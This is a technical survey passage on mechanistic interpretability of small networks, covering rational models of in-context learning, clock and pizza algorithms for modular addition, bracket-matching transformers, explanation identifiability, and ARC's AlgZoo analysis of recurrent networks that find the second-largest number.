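Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, applied a fitted reference to the training process. The Markov chain and regression experiments showed that a transformer can follow a generalizing predictor G even though a memorizing predictor M would have a lower training loss. Wurgaft and colleagues used rational analysis to ask which constraints would make following G optimal.

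They trained small transformers on three kinds of problem, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks in the training set.

| Setting | One task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of ball types | Averages the training urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws | Counts the draws, plus one imaginary ball of each type |
| Linear regression | A weight vector | Averages the training vectors, weighted by how well they fit the examples | Ridge regression |
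| Classification | An item with one of two labels | Uses the labels of the training items most like the new one | Uses the labels of the items in the context most like the new one |

Their model is *hierarchical*: M and G each apply Bayes' rule within a sequence, and the model applies it again over the course of training, to the choice between them. The network's forecast should then be

w × (M's forecast) + (1 − w) × (G's forecast), with w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

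Here η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of M after N training steps:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × [K(M)^β − K(G)^β].

ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's, so the first term is the evidence for memorizing. An ideal Bayesian learner would count every training sequence in full, so its evidence would grow in proportion to N. Neural networks usually learn less from each additional sequence, with the loss falling as a power of N, so in the model the evidence grows as N^(1−α).

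The second term is a prior that favours simple predictors. K is the length of the shortest program that carries out a predictor. Nobody can compute this length in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues ran four standard compression programs on each predictor's code and stored data and took the smallest result. M has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with the size of the training set.

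The researchers fitted only three parameters to the outputs of networks at different stages of training, without using the weights. α sets how quickly the value of further training data declines, β sets how steeply the prior penalises complexity, and γ scales the evidence.

The formula explains why generalization can come first and then fade. Suppose α is 0.5, the evidence term has reached 10 and the complexity term is 12. Then η is −2 and M's weight is 0.12. Training four times as long doubles the evidence term to 20, so η becomes 8 and M's weight exceeds 0.999. The switch, where η is zero, comes at 1.44 times the original training. If storing more tasks doubles the complexity term to 24, the switch comes at 5.76 times the original training, which is four times as late. In practice the delay grows even faster, because ΔL usually shrinks as the training tasks cover more of the full distribution.

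### How well the fitted model predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model separately for 72 combinations of setting, context length, task dimension and network width. Each combination had 11 training runs, which gave a grid of training times and numbers of tasks. They fitted the model on 80% of the points in each grid and held out the rest. Its predictions agreed closely with the transformers' forecasts in all three settings, with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification. Park and colleagues' weighted average of predictors needs new weights for every condition, so on many of these grids it would need more than 900 fitted numbers rather than the three in Wurgaft and colleagues' model.

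Where M and G nearly agree, forecasts can match closely even if w is wrong. If M gives a ball a probability of 0.30 and G gives it 0.32, an error of 0.5 in w changes the forecast by only 0.01. Comparing w directly is a stricter test. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated how far each network lay along the line from G to M, and this position correlated with the model's w at 0.98 or above in every setting, although they hadn't fitted the model to it. They apply the model only once some mixture of M and G describes the network well, so it doesn't cover the earliest part of training.

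The model also predicts that the training time before a network switches from G to M grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. It did, but the switches with 256 and 512 tasks came later than predicted. To see them, the researchers had to train for 2 million and 10 million steps respectively, compared with 100,000 in the main experiments.

According to the model, w should eventually approach 1 whenever M has the lower loss. With a constant learning rate, the networks' movement towards M seemed to level off early. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some networks closer to the predicted path, but the effect was fragile. In regression, it worked with 500 steps of learning-rate warmup but not with 5,000.

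Wurgaft and colleagues made one adjustment of the kind Bowers and Davis complained about. They multiplied G's complexity by five in three classification conditions only. In those conditions, networks trained on few tasks memorized them, but the model gave no strong reason to memorize because M and G had similar losses and their code compressed to about the same size.

The exponents raise a similar concern. When the researchers removed β, the model penalised complexity far too heavily, and when they removed α, it moved to memorization far too quickly. The networks therefore resemble an ideal Bayesian learner only after two adjustments to that ideal. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a bias towards simplicity and inefficient use of data. This claim is informative because the same three numbers describe 11 training runs, including conditions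 left out of the fit. It has less support beyond the range of the main experiments, and almost none where the researchers changed the complexity by hand.

The model's predictions for very long training also differ from earlier accounts. Raventós and colleagues claimed that, above their threshold of task diversity, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks approach both predictors, but approach M faster. In their model, generalization lasts indefinitely only if the two predictors' losses become almost equal. Gibson and colleagues instead attributed lasting generalization to limited capacity, which more training wouldn't overcome.

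### What a model of the outputs can show about mechanism

Carroll and others (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, arrived at a similar tradeoff from a theory of the weights. They studied Raventós and colleagues' regression task using Sumio Watanabe's theory of *singular models*, in which many settings of the parameters can give the same predictions. In that theory, the log odds between two solutions after n examples are approximately

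nΔL − Δλ ln n.

Here λ is roughly the number of parameters a solution effectively uses, and Δλ is how much larger λ is for the more accurate solution. The formula can favour the simpler solution early in training, but the loss term grows faster than the complexity penalty and eventually favours the more accurate one. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, this one gives every example full weight and has a complexity penalty that grows with the data.

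The main difference is what complexity refers to. λ depends on the architecture, so it is closer to how complex a solution is for a particular network. But as Wurgaft and colleagues point out, Carroll and others couldn't estimate it directly for the ideal predictors, so their analysis remained qualitative. The size of compressed code can be measured for any predictor, but it doesn't reflect that some operations are easier for a transformer than others. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and suggest replacing their measure with one that depends on the architecture.

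They also state that their model doesn't explain how training carries out the tradeoff or how a network combines the two predictors. The gap between the network and the memorizing optimum led them to describe when each predictor dominates, but the circuits remain unknown. Like Park and colleagues' weights, w needn't correspond to anything inside the network, and the model can't distinguish an induction head from a pooling circuit.

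A model of the outputs can still rule out some explanations. The transformers in the urn task had only one layer and never formed induction heads, but they too generalized and then memorized. So the decline of an induction head can't be the general cause of transient generalization, although it may be how the change happens in some networks.

Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of one part of the induction head, which raised the first threshold without changing the losses of M and G or the compressed size of their code. A loss-complexity model could describe the slowed networks after refitting α, β or γ, but it couldn't have predicted the new threshold, because it has no term for how quickly each part of a circuit learns.

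## Modular addition and bracket matching: correct networks with different mechanisms

Different circuits can produce the same outputs. This problem is easiest to study on tasks that have known answers and that small networks get right almost every time. Researchers have examined the mechanisms inside such networks and still disagree about whether the networks all work the same way.

### The clock algorithm

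Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. The reference assigns probability 1 to the right answer, so a network's gap is its log loss.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized those pairs first and learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Its final loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ nats. With almost no gap to study, they looked for the mechanism in the weights and activations, where they found periodic patterns throughout, and worked out an algorithm that later researchers called the *clock*.

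The clock algorithm places each number t on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the *frequency*. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face. To add 10 and 3:

1. Place 10 at 300°, which is the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, which is (0, 1).
2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates. The new cosine is cos 300° cos 90° − sin 300° sin 90° = 0.87, and the new sine is sin 300° cos 90° + cos 300° sin 90° = 0.5. This is the point at 30°.
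3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7 scores −1.

These scores are *logits*, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. The trained network added up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one higher scores about −2.

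Nanda and colleagues confirmed the role of these frequencies by intervening. Removing all the other frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five frequencies' sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar algorithm in a recurrent network, also using interventions. Language models appear to use trigonometry for ordinary addition too.

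### The pizza algorithm

Step 2 of the clock requires multiplication. Attention can multiply the two numbers' representations, because an attention weight that depends on one number multiplies a value vector that comes from the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with p = 59. In some of them, they fixed every attention weight at the same constant, so the attention layer could only add the two embeddings. The remaining nonlinearity was the MLP's *ReLU* function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

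The algorithm they describe in these networks averages the two points on the circle. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is at the same angle but further from the centre. The midpoint of 4 and 9 is at 195°, on the opposite side of the same line. All pairs that sum to 1 have midpoints on this line, so the network only needs to identify the midpoint's line. The algorithm is called *pizza* because the lines divide the disc into slices.

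Reading the line without caring about the side takes absolute values, which ReLU can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A useful approximation is |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which doubles the angle of the midpoint and gives the same result on both sides. The logit for answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's logit. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so it depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For the right answer on a 12-hour clock face, the formulas give:

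| Sum | Steps between the inputs | Clock logit | Pizza logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The last pair shows the algorithm's weakness. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, so the midpoint can't distinguish their answers, 2 and 4. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak logits. Using several frequencies helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

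Zhong and colleagues also found companion circles on which the angles are doubled. On the doubled clock face, 10 and 4 are both at 240°. The opposite point is at 60°, the position of the answer, 2, on the original circle. For 11 and 5, the same steps give 120°, the position of 4. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right with only one of its ordinary circles, 91.4% with three, and 100% with the three companion circles as well.

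### Reading the mechanism from confidence

Zhong and colleagues compared this constant-attention network with a standard one whose attention could vary. Both gave correct answers, but the logits for those answers depended strongly on the difference between the inputs only in the constant-attention network.

*Distance irrelevance* measures this from outputs alone. It is the typical spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread of those logits over all pairs. A low value means the difference accounts for most of the variation. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard network 0.85.

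The second measure, *gradient symmetricity*, requires access to the embeddings. It compares how a logit responds to small changes in each input number's embedding. The pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses should be identical. The clock multiplies them, so each response depends on the other number. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

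So there was a gap, but it didn't show up in the accuracy. A network that gives weaker logits to nearly opposite pairs is less confident about them, so more of its small remaining loss should come from those pairs. Zhong and colleagues first present the logits and gradients, which the clock algorithm can't explain, and then introduce the pizza algorithm to explain them.

They also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the scores of one-layer networks changed sharply from pizza-like to clock-like. This change happened at a larger share in wider networks.

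These results apply only to networks whose embeddings form circles. Among Zhong and colleagues' networks with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed their test for circles, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Some of the networks that failed the test arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, so networks can reach perfect accuracy through mechanisms other than the two that Zhong and colleagues explained. They left those other algorithms for later work.

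### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but they propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups of numbers.

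Each frequency groups the numbers differently. With p = 59 and k = 17, the number next to 0 on the circle is 7, because 7 × 17 is one more than a multiple of 59. The numbers closest to 30 are therefore 23 and 37, followed by 16 and 44. With k = 3, the closest are 10 and 50, followed by 11 and 49. Only 30 is in both groups, so knowing that the answer is in both would be enough to identify it. Real neurons respond to much larger groups, so a network needs more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the frequencies are chosen at random, a number of them proportional to log p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

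McCracken and colleagues also replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves, each the sum of one wave in a and one in b, and networks of many sizes and depths kept their accuracy. This supports the claim that first-layer neurons work alike across architectures. Later steps may still differ, and McCracken and colleagues allow for this. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

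In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, several of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and examined the inputs to MLP neurons that share a frequency. In both the clock and the pizza network, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected under the pizza algorithm. Neurons in the supposed clock were also most active when the two numbers were close together on the circle. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks, and the researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

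Part of the conflict with the clock account may arise because the two groups measured at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of sines and cosines to neuron activations after ReLU, while the later work used values from before ReLU. ReLU can produce such products from a simple sum, so Nanda and colleagues' main ablations don't show whether attention or the MLP does the multiplying. However, Nanda and colleagues also reported that two of the four attention heads already compute products.

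The difference in logits also needs an explanation. If both of Zhong and colleagues' networks start from a disc, a later step in one of them must even out its logits. A distance irrelevance of 0.85 is then good evidence that the network with that score differs from the other, but weaker evidence that it uses the clock. Whether the two networks count as using the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description is.

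### Matching brackets without a stack

For modular addition, researchers inferred different algorithms from a few trained networks. For bracket matching, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved how much networks that solve the task perfectly can differ in mechanism.

Their networks predicted the next symbol in strings of nested brackets, called *Dyck* strings, with two types of bracket and at most four open at once. After `({}`, for example, the next symbol could be `)` or a new opening bracket, but not `}`. In the training data, `)` follows with probability 0.5 and each opening bracket with probability 0.25. The reference's predictions depend only on how many brackets are open and the type of the last one still open.

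The textbook method for matching brackets uses a *stack*. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes it when its closing bracket appears, so the most recent unclosed bracket is always on top. A transformer could do something similar by attending to that bracket at every step, and earlier researchers had reported attention heads that seemed to do this.

Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a network can be optimal for strings of every length only if each matched pair contributes nothing to the second layer's attention output. Suppose each `{}` left a small remainder r. After `({}{}{}...`, the output would be the first bracket's contribution plus many copies of r. The network rescales this vector to a fixed length, so with enough pairs the first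 bracket's share would become too small for the network to tell which type to close.

This *balance condition* is also sufficient if the embeddings are varied enough and a large enough MLP follows. It only loosely constrains the attention pattern. A short value vector can offset a large attention weight on an opening bracket, as in the Mess3 networks, provided the ratio between the bracket's weight and its partner's is the same at every closing bracket. Even uniform attention works. In `({}`, the contributions of `{` and `}` cancel, so only the contribution of `(` reaches the MLP.

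Training produced this variety too. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings shorter than 28 symbols. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most didn't attend in a stack-like way. To measure the variation, they trained 40 networks from different starting weights and averaged the squared distance between their attention patterns on one string. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, which means much of the variation depended on leaving that layer unconstrained.

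On longer strings of 400 to 500 symbols, however, networks from standard training were far from optimal, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changing predictions when a block of matched brackets was placed before the input. This reduced the violation and improved accuracy on long strings. Analysing the optimum therefore gave them an internal property to measure and change, even though they couldn't predict the attention pattern from it.

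Their criticism is aimed at methods that examine one component at a time. They also proved that two transformers computing different functions can share any given weight matrix. Neither result rules out finding a mechanism by intervening on the network as a whole.

### Whether interventions single out one explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interventions are enough to identify a mechanism, using networks small enough to check a huge number of explanations. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A mechanism is *identifiable* if only one explanation passes the tests.

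Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They deleted parts of the network and kept every remaining circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activity. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.
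- **Algorithm first.** They chose two algorithms and looked for neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps. A match had to survive patching, with the output changing exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Four possible inputs are a weak test, which helps explain these numbers. A neuron with four different activations can be split into "low" and "high" at three places, and each split gives a different gate. Six such neurons would allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations before any check that the gates fit together.

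As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. A task with more inputs should also rule out more explanations, and modular addition with p = 59 has 3,481 inputs. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

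Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts what the network does and shows how to change it. Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter tests, such as requiring it to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the narrower question of whether two networks share a mechanism, whatever it is. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of its original or those of the other network. The *congruity* score is 1 if the two are equally likely to be closer, and 0 if the original is always closer.

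They tried the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They designed six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution, averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. It therefore distinguished mechanisms that accuracy could not, and also showed how similar they were.

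Sun and Toneva also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher, for reasons that remain unclear.

For the language models, the method relied on those earlier studies because Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside the circuits those studies had found. If several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, as in the XOR network, choosing a different one could change the variants and the score.

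## Small recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for a tiny XOR network, and all of them passed their tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds its own explanations to a stricter standard, requiring them to predict how often the network gets the answer wrong. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four kinds of simple task. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but it failed to understand one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort.

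### The task and the networks

Both networks belong to the family that ARC has studied longest. Each network receives a sequence of numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, scores every position, and answers with the highest-scoring one. The reference is the position of the second-largest number, so for 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9 the right answer is the fourth position. This reference is never wrong, so the gap between it and the network is the network's error rate.

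The network's state h is a list of d neuron activities that starts at zero. For each number x, the update is

h ← ReLU(Wh + ux),

and after the last number the scores are Rh. W, u and R are the trained weights, and there are no constant terms. With n numbers in the sequence, this makes d² + d + nd parameters. For three of the networks, ARC also built a network by hand to do the same task.

| Neurons | Numbers in sequence | Parameters | Trained accuracy | Handmade accuracy |
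|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

### Two standards for an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss or accuracy, meaning one deduced from the weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network whose structure suggests an average output of 0 but which returns 1 on a hundred tested inputs. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. With 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the weights connects the tested inputs to the others.

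ARC judges these estimates in two ways. One is *error against compute*, which compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. For the 432-parameter network, running 10,000 random sequences would typically give the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points and take about 29 million multiplications. A mechanistic estimate with as many multiplications should do at least as well. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC proposes averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or preferably over separate training runs, which would take more compute.

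The other is *surprise accounting*, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ counts as k bits. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs counts as a separate coin flip that came up TRUE, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, but an OR of random inputs is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the total falls to about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the negation of the top half. Checking this adds another 22 bits and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total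 falls to 23 bits.

These counts depend on what we choose to treat as random. For example, the OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. A training process that picks one in a million settings of the weights applies about 20 bits. By this standard, an explanation is incomplete until it accounts for the network's remaining errors. In most of the earlier cases, researchers could describe a mechanism convincingly without predicting those errors.

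### Ten parameters: the gap fully explained

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC first rescaled the neurons, which doesn't change what the network computes, so that one neuron receives +x and the other −x. Call their activities f and g. After x₀, only one of them is active: f if x₀ is positive and g if it is negative. When x₀ is positive, the second number changes them to

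f = ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and g = ReLU(rx₀ − x₁),

where p and r are the sizes of two recurrent weights. In the trained network, p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. The score for x₁ minus the score for x₀ is Bg − Af, with A and B positive, so the network chooses x₁ when this difference is positive. There are three cases.

| Second number | Active neurons | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Below px₀ | g | B(rx₀ − x₁) |
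| Between px₀ and rx₀ | Both | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Above rx₀ | f | A(px₀ − x₁) |

The difference is always positive in the top row, where x₁ is the smaller number, and always negative in the bottom row, where x₁ is the larger. The network can go wrong only in the middle row, where x₁ is close to x₀. To be right everywhere in that row, it needs Ap + Br to equal A + B, which means that the average of p and r, weighted by A and B, must be 1. Neither p nor r has to be 1 itself, so if A and B are equal, for example, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2 work perfectly.

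The same reasoning applies when x₀ is negative, with the other two recurrent weights. ARC found that the two coefficients in each middle region agreed to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

That figure determines the error rate. The network should switch its answer at the line x₁ = x₀, but it switches at a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, the angle between two lines is half the difference between their slopes, so the network is wrong in a wedge of 1/4,096 of a radian where both numbers are positive and a similar wedge where both are negative. Together the wedges cover 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of independent Gaussian numbers are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin, so the error rate is 1/2,048 divided by the 2π radians in a full circle. That is about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

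This estimate took a few operations. Random sampling would take about 13,000 sequences on average to find one error, and more than a million to measure the error rate to within 10%.

The surprise accounting goes as follows:

- The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1, cost 14 bits.
- Checking which coefficient is larger in the four regions with one active neuron costs 4 bits.
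- The near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle regions costs 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. Four of these bits look redundant because, in a region with one active neuron, the ratio of the coefficients is one of the recurrent weights, and ARC had already checked the sizes of those weights. A stricter count would be about 36 bits.

ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimization that selected the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal for the network to perform well. This is the least certain part of the argument, because ARC didn't measure that amount independently.

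The handmade network follows from this analysis. If all four recurrent weights have size 1, then f = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and g = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the network is always right. Because it has the same architecture as the trained network, it serves as a constrained reference and shows that the trained network's errors come from imperfect weights rather than too few neurons.

ARC found the mechanism in the weights and then used it to explain the gap. The errors alone would have been less informative, because they all occur on near-ties between numbers of the same sign, where many slightly inaccurate ways of comparing two numbers would also fail.

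### Thirty-two parameters: exploiting symmetry

Checking every region works for two neurons and two steps, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For much longer sequences, the list of checks would take far more bits than the weights contain. Since the size of the weights limits how much optimization could have gone into them, such a list couldn't count as a full understanding. Checking every region would also be too slow to compete with sampling.

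For the network with four neurons and three inputs, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of calculation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling, whereas the estimate for the ten-parameter network was far more efficient. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. The analysis again helped produce a better handmade network, with an error rate of about 0.01% instead of 1.5%.

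### Five neurons of the 432-parameter network

For the network with 16 neurons and ten steps, ARC could no longer go through the regions. It looked instead for neurons whose activities had a simple meaning, and found five (neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, counting from 0) that receive almost no input from the other eleven. After rescaling, many of the five neurons' weights are close to 0, 1 or −1.

Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. With weights rounded to whole numbers, their updates are

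h₂ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄) and h₄ ← ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄).

Let m be the sum h₂ + h₄ before the update. Neuron 2 takes the value m, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which x exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. The new sum is m + ReLU(x − m), which is the larger of m and x. Since the sum starts at zero, it always equals the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. Neuron 2 holds this maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds any increase since then.

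Neurons 6 and 7 compare the maximum with the newest number:

h₇ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x) and h₆ ← ReLU(h₂ − x).

Neuron 7 gives the distance from the newest number up to the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same, but because it uses only neuron 2, its maximum leaves out the number just before the newest. Neuron 1 combines all four:

h₁ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x).

Here h₆ − h₇ replaces the full maximum with one that leaves out a number. By the time neuron 1 has updated, that number is two places before the newest. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, the rounded weights give these activities:

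| Newest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

After the last number, neuron 1 leaves out the 1.2. The largest of the others is 0.9, the newest number, so neuron 1 is at zero while neuron 7 is at 0.3. The difference shows that the omitted number was the largest and exceeded the second-largest by 0.3.

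ARC calls these quantities *leave-one-out maxima*. Its handmade network extends the pattern to all ten positions, using 22 neurons, and is 99% accurate. The ten maxima determine the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but not the second-largest's position, because swapping the second- and third-largest numbers leaves all ten maxima unchanged. Both the handmade network and the trained one must therefore also use other information to find that position.

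### Why the explanation stops there

Most of the other eleven neurons in the trained network are more densely connected, so ARC couldn't isolate them in the same way. It also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. The handmade network shows that leave-one-out maxima can solve the task, but the trained network may use them only in part. The handmade network also isn't a fair measure of how well the trained network could have done, because the handmade one has six more neurons.

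Approximation errors are a further obstacle. The derivation above rounds weights to whole numbers, and neurons that depend on several others inherit all their errors. Suppose the network carried its running maximum forward with a weight of 1.01 instead of 1. After nine steps, a typical largest number of 1.54 would grow by about 0.14. The second- and third-largest of ten Gaussian numbers differ by only 0.35 on average, so errors of this size would matter for many sequences. Predicting the 4.7% error rate therefore requires keeping track of them.

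One way to handle such errors is to prove a bound on them. ARC supported work by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others that proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. The bounds became looser as the proofs became shorter, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of errors. When ARC approximated the error terms for the same transformer instead of bounding them, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy. ARC has not managed this for the 432-parameter network.

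ARC expects that a successful estimate would have to combine the analysis of individual neurons with the region-by-region method from the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this work. Its open challenge is to predict the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling does. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, even though it thinks matching sampling is easier than fully understanding the network.

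### Readers' attempts

Two readers described their attempts in comments on the LessWrong copy of *AlgZoo*. One fitted a linear model to the input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network:

input to neuron ≈ a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0).

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how many steps ago the largest appeared. The coefficients a and b depend on δ and differ between neurons. The model had an R² of 0.992, but about 0.95 for some subsets of the data.

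ARC's formulas already imply a model of this form for three of the four neurons. When M is positive, the input to neuron 7 is always M. The input to neuron 6 is S if the largest number was the most recent one and M otherwise. The input to neuron 1 switches in the same way one step later. The fit adds neuron 8 and supports the formulas over many sequences. However, the reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce the coefficients and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

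The other reader's work suggests an answer to that question. As further numbers arrive, the hidden state follows a spiral, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. For example, if the network turned the trace of an important number by 20 degrees at every step, a final angle of 60 degrees would mean that the number arrived three steps earlier.

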